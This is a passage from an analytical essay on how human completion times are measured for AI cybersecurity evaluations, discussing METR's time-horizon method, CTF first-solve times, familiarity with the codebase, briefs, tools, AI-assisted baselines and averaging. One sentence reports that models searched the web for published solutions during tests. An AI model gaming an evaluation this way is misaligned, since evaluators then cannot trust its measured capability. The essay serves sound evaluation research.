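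Palisade's result casts further doubt on the six-minute figure. Petrov and Volkov's horizon of 1.3 hours was 13 times as long, even though their competition took place about ten weeks before the release of the newest model Peters tested. Part of the difference presumably comes from using the median of strong teams instead of the single fastest team. Part must also come from the AI agents, since the developers of the best agent at Cyber Apocalypse had spent about 500 hours building it. The two studies also used different challenges, so we can't tell from them how much each factor contributed.

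Correcting the human times for CTF tasks upward would probably make progress look faster than a doubling every five months, because it would raise the newer models' horizons and leave the oldest models' about where they are. The oldest models in Peters's data could complete only terminal commands, whose times don't come from competitions.

Researchers could measure the error directly by having professionals do a sample of Cybench tasks and comparing their working times with the first solve times. A correction factor from one competition might still not suit another with a tenth as many teams. In November 2025 Peters planned instead to pay a security expert for time estimates and check them against first solve times where these existed. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 452*, the Lyptus study that followed included 291 tasks with estimates calibrated by ten professionals.

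### Recent records are no longer purely human

First solve times also change over the years. Security Boulevard's *The Death of the CTF* (2026) analysed 423 Hack The Box machines, which are deliberately vulnerable computers that players race to break into. Between March 2017 and October 2025, first solve times fell by about 16% a year, halving about every four years. They dropped further at every difficulty level after large language models arrived. Some of the long decline may come from more players joining, since a larger field produces a faster winner even if nobody improves.

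The effect of AI is easier to see at BSidesSF, a San Francisco competition with mostly easy and medium challenges. In 2025, only the winning team came close to solving everything, even though almost half the players had ChatGPT open. A year later, 16 teams solved every challenge, according to Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026).

Strong teams use AI heavily too. Agents appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams at Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. Kabir (2026), a former member of one of the world's top-ranked teams, writes in *The CTF scene is dead* that scoreboards no longer measure human skill cleanly. The newest first solve times are therefore poor human baselines, because the fastest team now probably uses AI.

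Solve times from older competitions are mostly human, but the solutions have been online for years, and AI models have probably trained on many of them. Peters also caught models searching the web for published solutions during the tests. An evaluator who wants new puzzles and purely human times now needs an organiser willing to separate human teams from those using AI, as Hack The Box did at NeuroGrid, and a way to check that the human teams worked without AI.

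## How much should the practitioner know about the target beforehand?

Competitors in a hacking contest all start from the same position, because the organisers have only just written the challenges. But some of the people who attack or defend real systems have worked on those systems for years, which can save them a lot of time.

It helps to separate three kinds of prior knowledge:

- General skill in the field, such as knowing how to intercept the traffic between a browser and a website.
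- Familiarity with the class of target, such as knowing how company networks built on Windows usually store passwords.
- Familiarity with the particular system, such as knowing that this company's old backup server still accepts a password from 2019.

Context here means knowledge of the particular system being tested, such as the password to a client's backup server. General skill and knowledge of Windows networks don't count, because a tester can use them at any client. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a software package's maintainer, who can often guess the cause of a new bug from earlier ones. The maintainer also knows where in the code to look, and whether the organisation would want a quick patch or a thorough fix.

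| Person | General security skill | Familiarity with the class of target | Familiarity with this system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly hired tester | High | Usually high, from earlier clients | None |
| Insider, such as an accountant with a grudge | Often low | Low, beyond the programs used at work | High for the parts the job involves |
| Long-term intruder | High | High | None at first, then growing for weeks or months |
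| In-house defender | High, though perhaps not in attacking | High | High |

A person can know a lot about the target without being very skilled. An accountant may know where the company keeps its payroll files but not how to get past a login page. A long-term intruder starts out knowing as little as a new tester, and learns by reading internal documents and watching the administrators work. An evaluator who times only the final theft is therefore measuring someone who already knows the target well, while timing from the break-in also includes the weeks of learning.

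### METR's experiment on its own code

The most direct evidence on how much context matters is scant and comes from software engineering. Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues (bug reports and requested changes) from one of METR's internal code repositories and made six tasks from them, splitting one issue that described two unrelated pieces of work. They recorded how long the repository's maintainers took and had outside contractors attempt the same work. Only four of the six tasks have a time for both groups.

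Maintainers graded each solution as they would review a colleague's proposed change. They gave it a 1 if they could accept it as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite.

| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plotting step that fails because a file path doesn't exist | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 |
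| Correct the weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| Second half of the split issue (the contractor did a slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1 |
| Write simple comments across ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 0.75 |

The finding that contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers comes from only these four rows. The ratios are also rough, because the maintainers' times look rounded and the contractor with the lowest ratio had not produced an acceptable solution after 113 minutes.

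Context explains only part of the gap. Some contractors had to look up what bootstrapping is (a standard way of estimating uncertainty by resampling data), or what DVC is (a tool for managing data files and the steps that process them). Someone who had used DVC in another job would have been faster without ever having seen METR's code. The AI researcher Samuel Albanie, commenting on the study, adds that METR's staff presumably went through a selection process that favours people who are good at such tasks.

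In every row, the contractor took between 64 and 93 minutes longer than the maintainer. That is a narrow range, and it fits a fixed cost of finding one's way around the code at least as well as it fits a multiplier:

newcomer's time = insider's time + familiarisation time

The difference matters for longer tasks. The other half of the split issue took a maintainer 235 minutes, and METR has no contractor time for it. If familiarisation always takes about 80 minutes, the average in the table, a contractor would need about five and a quarter hours, 1.3 times as long as the maintainer. If contractors are always 12 times slower, the geometric mean of the four ratios, the task would take them 47 hours. Four attempts are too few to settle this, but familiarisation time probably grows somewhat with the task, since bigger jobs involve more of the code.

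Kwa and colleagues also ran three AI systems from 2024 on these issues and found that the systems did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would. As a rough check, the predictions below apply the time-horizon formula to each system's horizon on METR's standard tasks. They assume a slope of 0.6, as in the earlier example, and average over the four tasks in the table above.

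| AI system | 50% horizon | Predicted success, maintainers' times | Predicted success, contractors' times | Actual average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 min | 56% | 13% | 0.09 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 29 min | 76% | 28% | 0.36 |
| o1 | 39 min | 80% | 33% | 0.43 |

The contractors' times come much closer for all three systems. But o1's average combines scores above 0.8 on two of the tasks with zeros on the other two. Writing comments across ten files took a maintainer less than five minutes, but none of the AI systems managed it in about 30 attempts. The AI systems also failed for different reasons than the contractors. They knew the tools well but got lost in the larger codebase, so the close match in the averages may be partly luck.

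### Estimates that assume a few hours of preparation

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of real issues from large open-source projects such as Django. Its human times are estimates of how long a fix would take an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code, not counting those hours. This engineer therefore knows the code better than METR's contractors do, but less well than a maintainer does.

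Kwa and colleagues tested these estimates by giving six of the tasks to their own contractors, who had no such preparation. Four of the tasks had an estimate of under 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The other two had an estimate of one to four hours, and both took between two and three. To compare the two sets of times, Kwa and colleagues turned each range into a single figure:

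| Estimated range | Single figure for the range | Contractors' average |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 min | 32.9 min |
| 1 to 4 hours | 120 min | 131.6 min |

The estimates are too low by a factor of eight on the easiest tasks but by only about a tenth on the longer ones. Needing a roughly fixed amount of time to get familiar with the code would produce this pattern, because half an hour of reading makes a five-minute fix take seven times as long but adds only a quarter to a two-hour one. Another possible cause is that the estimators were too optimistic about small fixes.

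The rule also affects how fast AI seems to improve. On METR's tasks, o1's horizon was about six times that of the older Claude 3 Opus (39 minutes against 6.4). On SWE-bench Verified, it was about 62 times as long (51 minutes against 0.83). The tasks differ in other ways too, but very short human times for easy fixes lower the horizons of weaker systems and hardly affect those of stronger ones. Kwa and colleagues suggest this as a reason horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks.

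### Does a low-context yardstick flatter AI systems?

In *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* (2025), Steve Newman compares METR's contractors to new hires on their first day. METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on tasks that take people 50 minutes, but someone who already knew the code might need only 3 to 10 minutes for the same work. Newman therefore divides the horizon by ten to account for familiarity with the code, and by another five to raise the success rate from 50% to 80%. AI systems would need 5.6 doublings to make up that fiftyfold difference, which would take over three years if horizons double every seven months.

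A commenter objected that the factor of 5 to 18 comes from applying months of accumulated knowledge to tasks that take a few minutes. The commenter suggested that on a task that takes an informed person a month, a newcomer might need two months, or six in a particularly tricky field. Newman agreed that the gap should shrink as tasks get longer, but still wanted to substantially discount the then-current horizons of around an hour.

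If familiarisation takes a roughly fixed amount of time, both are right. Suppose it takes 80 minutes. A task that takes a newcomer 90 minutes then takes an insider 10, and one that takes a newcomer three hours takes an insider 100 minutes. An AI system that progresses from the first task to the second has doubled its horizon measured against newcomers and increased it tenfold measured against insiders. The low-context baseline would make AI look more capable than it is in absolute terms, but would make its progress look slower. Newman also mentions this possibility.

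If newcomers needed a fixed 80 minutes more than insiders, the correction would matter much less now than in 2025. Taking 80 minutes off a 16-hour task, about the longest that METR's standard suite can measure reliably, shortens it by 8%. The commenter's guess of a factor of two to six for month-long tasks implies that the extra time grows with task length, which would make the correction much larger. Timing newcomers and insiders on the same day-long tasks would show which estimate is closer.

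Albanie draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same experiment. Albanie also puts the benefit of knowing the codebase at about tenfold, but points out that companies give new staff a lot of information that AI agents don't receive, such as emails, chat threads, plans and records of past work. AI systems can read all this far faster than people. Albanie expects them to gain most of the benefit that staff get from settling into a job once they have access to it, so a trend based on low-context tasks would underestimate them.

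This is plausible, but access alone wasn't enough in 2024. The AI systems in METR's experiment had access to the repository and still struggled with the kind of broad understanding that the maintainers had. Newer systems may do better, and evaluators could test this by running the same tasks with and without the documents a new employee would receive.

In response to criticism, METR accepts that its contractors and the AI agents both know much less about a task than a professional who does similar work every day, so its human times are probably longer than an expert's. It tries to limit this problem by choosing isolated tasks that need no prior knowledge of a codebase, which METR (2026) calls low-context tasks.

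*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* (2025) argues that choosing such tasks doesn't solve the problem. Most programming depends heavily on context, and people may have an advantage over AI in using it. Tasks that don't need context leave that advantage out of the test. The critique instead proposes using tasks with a realistic amount of context and baseliners who already know the code. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* similarly notes that METR's closed tasks are very different from real work, which comes in bundles that are hard to separate.

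METR's comparison is fair as a contest between two newcomers, but the critics are right that it is a poor guide to how much of an existing employee's time an AI system could save. It is also hard to ensure that the human and the AI system know equally little about the target. An AI model was probably trained on Django's public code, which a contractor may never have opened. METR avoided this problem in its experiment by using issues from an internal repository that the AI systems had not seen.

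### What a security brief gives away

Outside attackers are new to the target, so much of the criticism of low-context times doesn't apply to their attacks. A programmer who learns a codebase benefits for years, but a criminal who robs one company may never need to know its network again, so the hours spent mapping it count toward the time the attack takes. Widely used software is an exception, because an attacker who studies one remote-access product can use that knowledge against thousands of companies.

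A newcomer's time on a task overestimates how long an insider or in-house defender would need. A defender who already knows which servers hold customer data doesn't have to spend time finding out during an emergency.

In a test, the practitioner's starting knowledge of the target comes largely from the brief, meaning the instructions and materials the evaluator provides. A more detailed brief can give a newcomer an insider's knowledge, but it also removes part of the work.

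| The brief includes | Work it removes | Who might really start with this |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Working out from outside how the program behaves | A developer, a hired auditor, or anyone if the software is open source |
| A description of the flaw | Most of the search for it | An attacker using a published flaw that the target hasn't fixed |
| An input that triggers the flaw, with the crash log | Reproducing the flaw | A maintainer who has received a complete bug report |
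| A login or a machine inside the network | Breaking in | An employee, or a criminal who has bought a stolen password |

A task that provides source code needs a baseliner who is good at reading code, while a task that provides only a compiled program needs one who can reverse engineer it. The head of the penetration-testing firm in the university study by Lin and colleagues, who rated their own reverse engineering skill 2 out of 10, might do well with the source code and make no progress without it. The two versions need separate human completion times, and perhaps different baseliners.

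Giving the tester a description of the flaw changes the task even more, because even the best-informed insiders usually lack that information. Long experience with a system helps people search it faster, but they still don't normally know where an undiscovered flaw is, since a developer who knew would probably have fixed it.

*CyberGym* (2025), a test in which AI agents must trigger flaws that people have already found in real software, varies how much the agent is told about each flaw. At the lowest level, the agent receives only the code from before the fix. The main level adds a written description of details such as the flaw's type, cause and approximate location. Higher levels add a crash trace, which names functions, files and line numbers, or the fix itself. These levels imitate real situations. Public vulnerability reports often describe a flaw without a working example, and a vendor's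 patch reveals the flaw to anyone who compares the old code with the new.

Results for AI systems show how much the brief can matter. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) gave Anthropic's Opus 4.5 up to 90 minutes and $10 for each of 615 tasks. When the model received an input that triggered the flaw and the resulting crash log, it patched 82.3% of the flaws. When it had to find a flaw itself, it caused a crash in only 24.9% of tasks. It wrote a patch that stopped the crash and passed the software's tests in 19.2% of tasks, and the patch also fixed the flaw the test's designers had in mind in just 7.6%. These results show that finding a flaw and repairing a known one are very different tasks, but success rates for one model from late 2025 can't show how many hours a description would save a person.

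*CWE-bench* (2026) criticises other tests of software repair for providing a description of the flaw, an input that triggers it or a hint about its location. It argues that this help reduces discovery to the repair of a known flaw, whereas a real defender has to find and fix every flaw without breaking the software. If a professional takes two hours to repair a flaw from a description, that time is a useful human baseline for handling bug reports, but weak evidence of how long the same person would take to secure the program.

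A practitioner who is given initial access skips the break-in, when an outsider might trick an employee into revealing a password or exploit an internet-facing server. For example, AISI's cyber ranges start the attacker inside the network, so their human times exclude this stage. That suits a study of insiders or of criminals who buy access from others. An evaluator describing a complete attack by an outsider would need to add the time taken to break in, which may depend more on the company's staff than on the attacker's technical skill.

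The evaluator should give the baseliner and the AI system the same information about the target, however much that is. Suppose a tester needs eight hours to find a flaw and two to exploit it, but the AI system receives a description of the flaw. If the AI system succeeds, calling this a ten-hour task credits it with eight hours of searching it didn't have to do.

Evaluators could measure how disclosure affects human testers by adapting the design of *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), which gives AI systems some tasks with instructions alone and others with added hints about where to look in the source code. A human version would divide testers of similar skill into two groups and give only one group the hints. To measure the effect of familiarity with the system separately, evaluators could give the same testers a second, unrelated flaw in the same software and compare their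 times with those of equally skilled testers new to the software.

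## Which tools may the practitioner use, and may they include AI?

Two equally skilled testers with the same brief can take very different times if only one has a decompiler, a program that turns compiled software back into something close to readable source code. The work is slow even with a decompiler. *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019) cites a study in which people needed 39 minutes on average to answer common malware-analysis questions about decompiled snippets of under 150 lines.

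Security professionals rely on many other tools too:

| Tool | What it does | What a person does without it |
|---|---|---|
| Decompiler | Produces readable code from a compiled program | Reads processor instructions, roughly twice as much text |
| Debugger | Pauses a running program and shows its memory | Works out the contents of memory by reasoning or repeated guesses |
| Scanner | Checks many machines or web pages for open services and known flaws | Checks them one at a time |
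| Fuzzer | Feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it crash | Looks for the flaw by reading the code |
| Intercepting proxy | Shows and edits the messages between a browser and a website | Writes code to build each message |
| Personal scripts | Automate steps the person has done before | Writes them again |
| Web search | Finds manuals, error messages and known flaws | Relies on memory and experiment |
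| Published solution | Gives away the answer | Solves the task |

The time a missing tool adds depends on the task. If a manual check takes two minutes per machine, a tester without a scanner needs ten minutes for a network of five machines, but 267 hours for the 8,000 machines in Lin and colleagues' university study. A missing script adds about the same time on any target, because the tester has to write it again. Taking away a fuzzer can make a task impossible for anyone who can't spot the flaw by reading the code, so the rules on tools also affect who finishes.

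Beginners may depend more than experts on which tool they get. In *ALT4Decompile* (2025), 12 people rated the output of an experimental AI-based decompiler. Those with only basic knowledge benefited most. People with over four years' experience gave lower ratings because they could already read the output of ordinary commercial decompilers. These are opinions from a very small group, not measured times.

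Published solutions are the only item in the table that evaluators should always forbid. A tester who finds one is no longer doing the task, and the recorded time mostly shows how long the search took.

### Equal provision or normal working conditions?

For the remaining tools, evaluators can either give the practitioner the same environment and tools as the AI system (equal provision) or let them work as they would for a client, on their own computer with their own tools, scripts and notes (normal working conditions).

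METR generally gives its baseliners "the same instructions and affordances as the AI agents". For the HCAST tasks, the baseliners worked in Vivaria, the platform on which METR runs its agents. Doria and colleagues instead matched the AI systems' tools to those of the people in the earlier reverse-engineering experiment. Those people could examine the two programs in IDA Pro, a commercial decompiler, but could not run them, so the AI systems got no debugger either.

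The case for giving human baseliners and AI systems the same tools is that it leaves fewer explanations for a difference in their results. If a person with a debugger succeeds in an hour and an AI system without one fails, the AI may have failed because it lacked the skill or because it lacked the debugger. A baseliner's success with the same tools also proves that the task is possible with them. Another team can reproduce the setup, which it couldn't do if a tester used private scripts. The baseliner's completion time then measures how hard the task is for a person under those fixed conditions.

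The case for normal working conditions is that people who hear "a six-hour task" want to know how much professional work it represents. Suppose a tester needs four hours on their own computer but six in the evaluator's environment, because they have to spend two hours installing programs and rewriting scripts. Under equal provision, an AI system that succeeds gets credit for six hours of work, although a client would have paid for only four.

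In METR's recordings of tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes, Kwa and colleagues found that baseliners spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Some of this overhead would occur in any test, but an unfamiliar environment probably increases it.

Giving the person and the AI system the same tools can also favour the AI system. A ban on web search stops the person from looking things up in online manuals, while the AI system keeps whatever it memorised from them in training. METR's baseliners spent much of their time recalling such information even with a search engine, and would presumably have spent more without one.

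The same program can also be easier for people to use than for AI agents, or the reverse. People work in IDA Pro through windows and menus, but Doria and colleagues' agents operated it through 61 commands. When they instead gave the AI models the complete decompiled program at once, models with downloadable weights improved substantially, while leading commercial models showed no significant change. An awkward environment can therefore lower the performance of some AI systems as well as people.

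A reasonable compromise is to give the practitioner and the AI system the same standard security tools, and let the practitioner add personal scripts as long as none contains a solution to the task. The practitioner can then work closer to their normal speed, and the AI system still has the basic tools. This doesn't settle whether the practitioner may use AI.

### Banning AI assistance

Under a strict reading of equal provision, the person would not get an AI assistant, since the AI system being tested has no second AI to consult. METR recorded baseliners' screens and audio to prevent cheating, and Kwa and colleagues discarded attempts that used disallowed AI tools.

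METR made an exception for the seven machine-learning problems in RE-Bench, where baseliners had AI tools. METR fixes the human time for these problems at eight hours and sets the pass mark at the average score of people who worked for about that long, so AI tools can't shorten the human time but can raise the pass mark. An agent may then have to match the score of a person who had AI tools to get credit for an eight-hour task.

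A ban on AI is becoming difficult to write. EURECOM (2025), a French research institute, notes that analysts increasingly use AI assistants inside their decompilers, through plugins such as aiDAPal for IDA Pro. A rule that permits IDA Pro but forbids AI therefore has to specify which plugins the tester must remove. The evaluator also needs a rule for search engines that put an AI-written answer above the results.

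Banning AI now also affects who is willing to take part. The best evidence comes from software development. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) describes METR's repeat of an experiment from early 2025. Developers submitted tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. In the original experiment, tasks took 19% longer with AI.

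The new experiment began in August 2025 with 57 developers and collected over 800 tasks. This time, more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant didn't finish any of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed, but it thinks developers' higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

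Developers from the original study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, but METR thinks they probably understate the speedup because some people and tasks were missing from the study. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

In an invented example, a developer has four tasks that each take 5 hours with or without AI, and a fifth that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. All five take 40 hours without AI and 22 with it, a saving of 45%. If the developer leaves the fifth task out of the study, the measured saving is zero.

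TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found some support for a bias in this direction. The speed-up was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. The difference is smaller than the developers' comments might suggest, but the analysis can't include the tasks they never submitted.

For a human baseline, losing the 20-hour attempt is a bigger problem than misjudging the speed-up. Evaluators most need human times for long tasks, which are probably the ones people least want to do without AI. Evaluators can assign tasks instead of letting people choose, but the volunteers will still be people willing to work without AI. They may be unusually fast because they have stayed in practice, or slower than the people who left if the best professionals adopted AI first.

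Security evaluators may find it easier to recruit people willing to work without AI, because some security staff work on isolated networks or for clients who forbid sending data to AI companies. Competitors were still willing to do so in November 2025, when about eight times as many teams competed without AI agents as with them in Hack The Box's NeuroGrid competition. But a weekend competition is a much smaller commitment than weeks of paid work without AI, and the strongest hacking teams have since begun using AI heavily.

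### How much faster are security practitioners with AI?

Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares AI teams with human-only teams in the NeuroGrid competition. The AI teams connected agents to the competition platform and supervised them. Of the 120 AI teams that attempted a challenge, 87 solved at least one, compared with 441 of the 958 human-only teams. The table compares the AI teams' results with those of human-only teams of similar rank.

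| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate | AI teams' speed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times as high | 1.4 times as fast |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times as high | 2.9 times as fast |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times as high | 4.1 times as fast |

Among stronger teams, AI made less difference to how many challenges they solved and more difference to how fast they solved them. Hack The Box reports in a blog post that lower-ranked AI teams were 12.5% slower, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. If the fourfold difference held for professionals, allowing AI would reduce a task's human time from eight hours to two.

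The data is too weak for that conversion. Teams chose whether to use AI, so the best AI teams may have been better teams anyway. If the percentages refer to teams that attempted a challenge, the top 5% contains only six AI teams, compared with 48 human-only teams. The speeds cover only teams that solved each challenge. AI probably helped some weak teams get their first solves, and their slow times make the AI group look slower. The figures also don't show how long people worked, since an agent might run for an hour while its supervisor spends five minutes on it.

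The solve-rate figures also need care because Hack The Box calculates a ratio of AI teams' to human-only teams' solve rates for each challenge, then averages the ratios. This gives challenges that hardly anyone solves as much influence as easy ones. Suppose 40% of AI teams and 20% of human-only teams solve one challenge, and 5% and 1% solve another. The ratios are 2 and 5, so the reported advantage would be 3.5, even though the AI teams' average solve rate of 22.5% is only 2.1 times the human-only teams' 10.5%.

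As a training company, Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in the result. In its briefing, it advises companies to buy AI tools and train staff to use them. Still, it reports some results unfavorable to AI. The best AI team solved 32 challenges, four fewer than the best human-only team, and there were three challenges that no AI team solved.

A more carefully controlled study found nearly the opposite pattern. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse-engineering experiment that supplied Doria and colleagues' human data. Half of the participants were novices and half were experts. AI assistance roughly doubled the rate at which novices came to understand a program, which brought them up to the experts' level, while the experts gained almost nothing.

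The difference may come from how people used the AI. Novices in the Basque experiment benefited mainly from summaries of what each part of the program did, which experts can often work out unaided. NeuroGrid's agents could carry out whole stretches of work, and an expert can better direct them and notice their mistakes. This explanation fits RAND's trial with chatbots, in which novices also seemed to gain more. So the speed-up for a skilled practitioner could be anywhere from negligible to fourfold, and readers learn very little from the label "with AI" unless the study names the system and describes how people used it.

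### Why a baseline with AI keeps moving

Even a precise description goes out of date when the next model is released. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing AI model further. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

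The figure comes from one machine-learning task in a preliminary study, so it could be quite different for security work. The design is still useful for security evaluations because nobody has to work without AI. Evaluators can use it to measure how much faster people get from one model to the next, but not how long people would need without AI.

If evaluators allowed people to use the latest AI, the results could show almost no progress even when AI systems had improved substantially. Suppose an AI system has a 50% time horizon of 10 hours, measured against people working without AI. People using the AI assistants available at the time do the same tasks in 5 hours. A newer system then doubles the horizon to 20 unaided hours. People would need 10 hours for these longer tasks with the old assistants, but only 5.6 with new assistants that make them 1.8 times as fast as the old ones did. Measured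 against people using the latest AI, the horizon has risen only from 5 hours to 5.6, although the system can now do tasks that take unaided people twice as long.

The problem gets worse when the assistant can do the whole task, as Claude Code did in RAND's follow-up. A person with Claude Code would need only a few minutes of active time to start it and check the result, so all these tasks would count as very short, even if an unaided expert would need days. The time with AI still shows how little effort an attack now takes, but it can no longer be used to measure how capable the AI system is.

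A baseline without AI avoids this, but it describes a kind of practitioner who is becoming rare. If a task takes ten hours without AI, that time may still be a good measure of the task's difficulty but be of little use to an employer whose staff now do the same work in three hours with AI.

Evaluators could also let every baseliner use the same AI model for years. This would keep the baseline stable and might satisfy some people who refuse to work without AI, though anyone used to the newest agents may find a two-year-old model nearly as frustrating as having no AI. A model with downloadable weights would be safer, because companies eventually withdraw commercial models.

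Unaided times that evaluators have already recorded remain valid, because new AI models don't change how long the participants took. But evaluators will be short of unaided times for new tasks, especially tasks long enough to challenge the latest AI systems.

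## Which hours count, and what becomes of failed attempts?

Suppose a penetration tester working without AI receives a brief at 9 a.m. on Monday and delivers a report at 2 p.m. on Tuesday. The invented log below accounts for those 29 hours. The last column shows how METR treats each item on its longer tasks, going by the appendix on human baselines in Kwa and colleagues.

| Item | Invented time | METR's treatment |
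|---|---|---|
| Reading the brief | 0.5 hours | Counts |
| Setting up the environment | 1 hour | METR supplies a prepared environment, with no stated rule for further set-up |
| Learning an unfamiliar technique | 2 hours | Counts |
| Finding and exploiting the flaw | 4 hours | Counts |
| Waiting for a password-guessing run | 6 hours | No stated rule |
| Meals and a night's sleep | 13 hours | No stated rule |
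| Writing the report | 2.5 hours | No stated rule, but a program scores the tasks, so there is little to write |

An evaluator could call this a 4-hour task (the hacking alone), a 10-hour task (all active time) or a 29-hour task (elapsed time). Kinniment and colleagues describe separately how METR's newest tasks were baselined, so the rules in the table may not apply to those tasks.

### When the clock should run

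It seems fair to count the time a person spends reading the brief, since the AI system has to read it too. On short tasks, though, instructions can take up most of the recorded time. METR's usual set-up also adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds, which is too much for an action that takes two seconds. For its single-step software actions, METR therefore built a web app whose timer starts after the general instructions and stops when the person chooses an answer. Timing single terminal commands, like the 200 that Peters wrote, raises the same problem.

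Time spent learning is harder to classify, though METR counts it. If a baseliner logs two hours of reading about a basic technique, the evaluator has probably hired someone from the wrong speciality. Hiring a different baseliner would fix that better than changing which hours count.

Waiting matters more in security than in most software work, because scans and guessing attacks can run for hours unattended. Eight lowercase letters can form about 209 billion passwords. A computer that tries 10 million a second needs 5.8 hours to test them all, and one that tries 10 billion a second needs 21 seconds. If waiting counts, the human time for this task depends mainly on the hardware. It makes sense to exclude waiting time when measuring skilled labour, since the tester can do other work meanwhile, and to include it when asking how long defenders would have to notice the attack.

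Breaks are easy to exclude with the right software. UK AISI's *Human Agent* runs human baselines in the same environment and with the same scoring as AI evaluations, and baseliners can stop and restart the clock with typed commands. In January 2026, METR moved its evaluations to Inspect, the AISI framework that includes this tool.

A baseliner who can stop the clock may solve the problem during a break, such as a walk, and the recorded time won't include that thinking. The tool records terminal sessions by default, but this doesn't capture what baseliners look up in a separate web browser. METR's screen and audio recordings give a reviewer more to check.

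If baseliners may use AI, their recorded time includes time spent dealing with the assistant's refusals. That time reflects the AI company's safeguards more than the difficulty of the hacking. In the RAND trial by Aguirre and colleagues, half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups.

Clients pay for report writing, but a CTF challenge ends with the flag. If the AI system only has to submit a flag, the human baseline should exclude the 2.5 hours logged for report writing. Including them would credit the system with work it didn't do.

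### What bonuses encourage

METR paid its baseliners for up to eight hours per task, with bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners. It also asked them to work as quickly as possible. Their times are probably shorter than they would be on an ordinary working day, when a tester on a client's live network, for example, has to keep notes and avoid crashing anything.

The bonuses also give people a reason to abandon hard tasks. Suppose a baseliner has worked for three hours and expects to need five more, with a 50% chance of a $200 success bonus. The expected bonus is $20 for each remaining hour, on top of normal pay. A new one-hour task with an 80% chance of a $50 bonus is worth $40 an hour, so it makes sense to quit. The speed bonus strengthens this incentive, because someone who is already slow has little chance of winning it.

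Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the payment scheme encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they could expect to earn more. Most mistakes on METR's tasks do little harm to an attempt, but submitting a wrong guess too early is an exception.

Evaluators can reduce wrong guesses by letting people check their answers. UK AISI's tool has an option, off by default, that shows the baseliner the score an answer would get. With it on, a person who would have failed after three hours with a wrong answer can carry on and perhaps succeed after five. The human time for the task may then go up, even though the task is the same. The AI system would need the same option for a fair comparison.

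### Fixing the hours and measuring the result

METR's RE-Bench tasks, which are machine-learning research problems, avoid most of these difficulties by fixing the time instead of the score. On HCAST, the larger collection, METR sets a target score and measures how long people take to reach it. On RE-Bench, it gave people eight hours to get the best score they could, then used their average score as the pass mark for an eight-hour task.

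Under this design, participants gain nothing by quitting early, and weak results still count toward the average. If scores spread evenly around the mean, about half the participants would pass after eight hours, so "an eight-hour task at 50% reliability" describes the humans as well as the AI systems. The drawback is that the design assumes the task takes eight hours. If most people reached their final score after four hours and then got stuck, METR would still call it an eight-hour task.

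This format would suit some security work. Lin and colleagues did something similar when they gave ten professionals up to ten hours on a university network and scored their findings. The format doesn't suit a task with a single flag, which a person either recovers or doesn't.

### Geometric or arithmetic mean?

When several people finish a task, the evaluator has to combine their times. METR uses the geometric mean. For times of 1, 4 and 16 hours, that is 4 hours (the cube root of 1 × 4 × 16), while the ordinary average is 7.

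METR researcher David Rein explains on the AI-risk podcast AXRP, in the episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that METR uses the geometric mean of completion times because some people take much longer than others and it doesn't want them to dominate the result. Kwa and colleagues add that the geometric mean predicts AI performance better than the arithmetic mean does. Completion times are roughly lognormal, with a few very slow people and no equally extreme fast ones.

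Times for hacking puzzles show the same pattern. In the survey by Schachner and Wachter, players reported an average of 7.67 hours for one puzzle, with a standard deviation of 9.07. Times can't go below zero, so a standard deviation larger than the average suggests a few very long attempts. If the times were lognormal, their geometric mean would be about 5 hours.

In the list of limitations he published through METR, Kwa puts the difference at about 25%, with the arithmetic mean higher. The spread of individual times explains this figure well. METR (2026) estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.78 in the natural logarithm of the time. For lognormal times, the expected values of the two means differ by

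arithmetic mean / geometric mean = exp(s²/2 × (1 − 1/n))

where s is that standard deviation and n is the number of people who finished. With s = 0.78, the gap is 16% for two people, 26% for four and 36% for a very large group. METR had 286 successful attempts on about 76 HCAST tasks, a little under four per task, and the formula then gives 25%.

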